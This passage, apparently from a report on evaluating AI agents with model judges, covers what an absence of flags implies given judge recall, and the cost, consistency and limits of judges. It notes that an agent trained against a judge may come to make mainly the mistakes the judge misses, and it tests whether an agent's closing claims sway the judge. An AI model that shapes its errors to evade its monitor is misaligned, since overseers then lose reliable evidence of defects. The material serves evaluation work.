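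A safety evaluation often ends with no flagged runs, and what that result means depends on recall. If a judge flags none of n independent runs, the true defect rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / (n × R)

If a judge finds no defects in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs with a defect is 0.3% if the judge has perfect recall and 1.4% if its recall is 22%. If its recall is unknown, the result sets no limit.

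The recall has to be for the type of defect in question. In Ghafouri's hospital study, the average judge caught 98% of wrong-patient errors but only 49% of misreported values, so with the same 1,000 unflagged runs, the upper limit on the rate of misreported values would be twice the limit for wrong-patient errors.

Unflagged runs, however many there are, provide no evidence about defects that leave the judge's view unchanged.

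Training an agent against a judge makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. The agent may be making fewer mistakes, or its remaining mistakes may be ones the judge misses. Recall measured before training can't show which is true, so the evaluator has to measure it again on the trained agent's work, preferably with a judge or a human check that played no part in the training. Anyone who publishes a safety score from a model judge should also state how many runs the judge graded, what information it was given, and its recall for each type of defect, because readers need these details to tell how much an absence of flags rules out.

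### What judges still do better than the alternatives

Model judges cost a few cents per conversation, according to Bodhwani and colleagues, so a team can afford to grade every run. That coverage can make up for low recall. Suppose 50 of 10,000 runs are defective. A person who reads 200 random runs will encounter one defective run on average. A judge with a recall of 22% and a false-alarm rate of 3% will flag about 310 runs, including 11 defective ones. At six minutes per run, reading the flagged runs takes 31 hours and reading the random sample takes 20. A careful reader will therefore find about seven times as many defects per hour in the flagged runs as in the random sample.

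The random sample is still necessary because the flagged runs provide no information about the 39 defects that the judge missed. A large enough sample can show how common defects are and what kinds the judge overlooks.

Some systems let a judge decide only the cases where its error rate stays within a set limit and send the rest to people. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small, specially trained judge could replace 30 of every 100 hours of human review on one set of runs and 59 on another, with an error rate of at most 10% on the runs it decided. Four of six frontier-model configurations could not meet that limit on any useful share of either set. The limit would need to be stricter for a reliable agent, because if only 5% of runs are defective, a judge that passes every run has an error rate of just 5% but misses every defect.

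Judges are also fairly consistent. When Li resubmitted the same patches to the same judges, 88% to 92% of the verdicts stayed the same. Two experts in web agents agreed on 89% of runs, although agreement between two people is a harder test than getting the same verdict from one judge twice.

Human ratings can be uninformative if people answer the wrong question. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate how satisfying 150 customer-service conversations were. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150, so a satisfied rating was no evidence that the agent had succeeded. On a larger set of conversations, a model judge was given the tool calls and told to decide whether the agent had resolved the task. The agent had failed in 20% of the conversations this judge accepted, compared with 40% overall. The judge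 had better evidence and a more relevant question, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better reviewers than people.

Judges may also be less swayed by an agent's claims than some earlier examples suggest. Li had the judges grade each patch both with and without the agent's closing message, in random order. The message did not measurably increase the share of failed patches the judges accepted, and any average increase was probably below four percentage points. The messages were short and attached to code, so a long trajectory full of the agent's reasoning could have a different effect.

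Outcome checks make mistakes too, so some apparent errors by judges may be correct verdicts. Li gave GPT-5.5 the software maintainers' own fix and asked it to review disputed patches without telling it the test results or the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 86 of 175 patches that passed but that most judges rejected, and on 41 of 175 that failed but that most judges accepted. Where the tests and all the judges agreed, it disagreed with them in only about 3% of cases. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and Li had prepared the same patches for two human reviewers but did not yet have their labels. It is therefore still unknown how many the tests graded wrongly.
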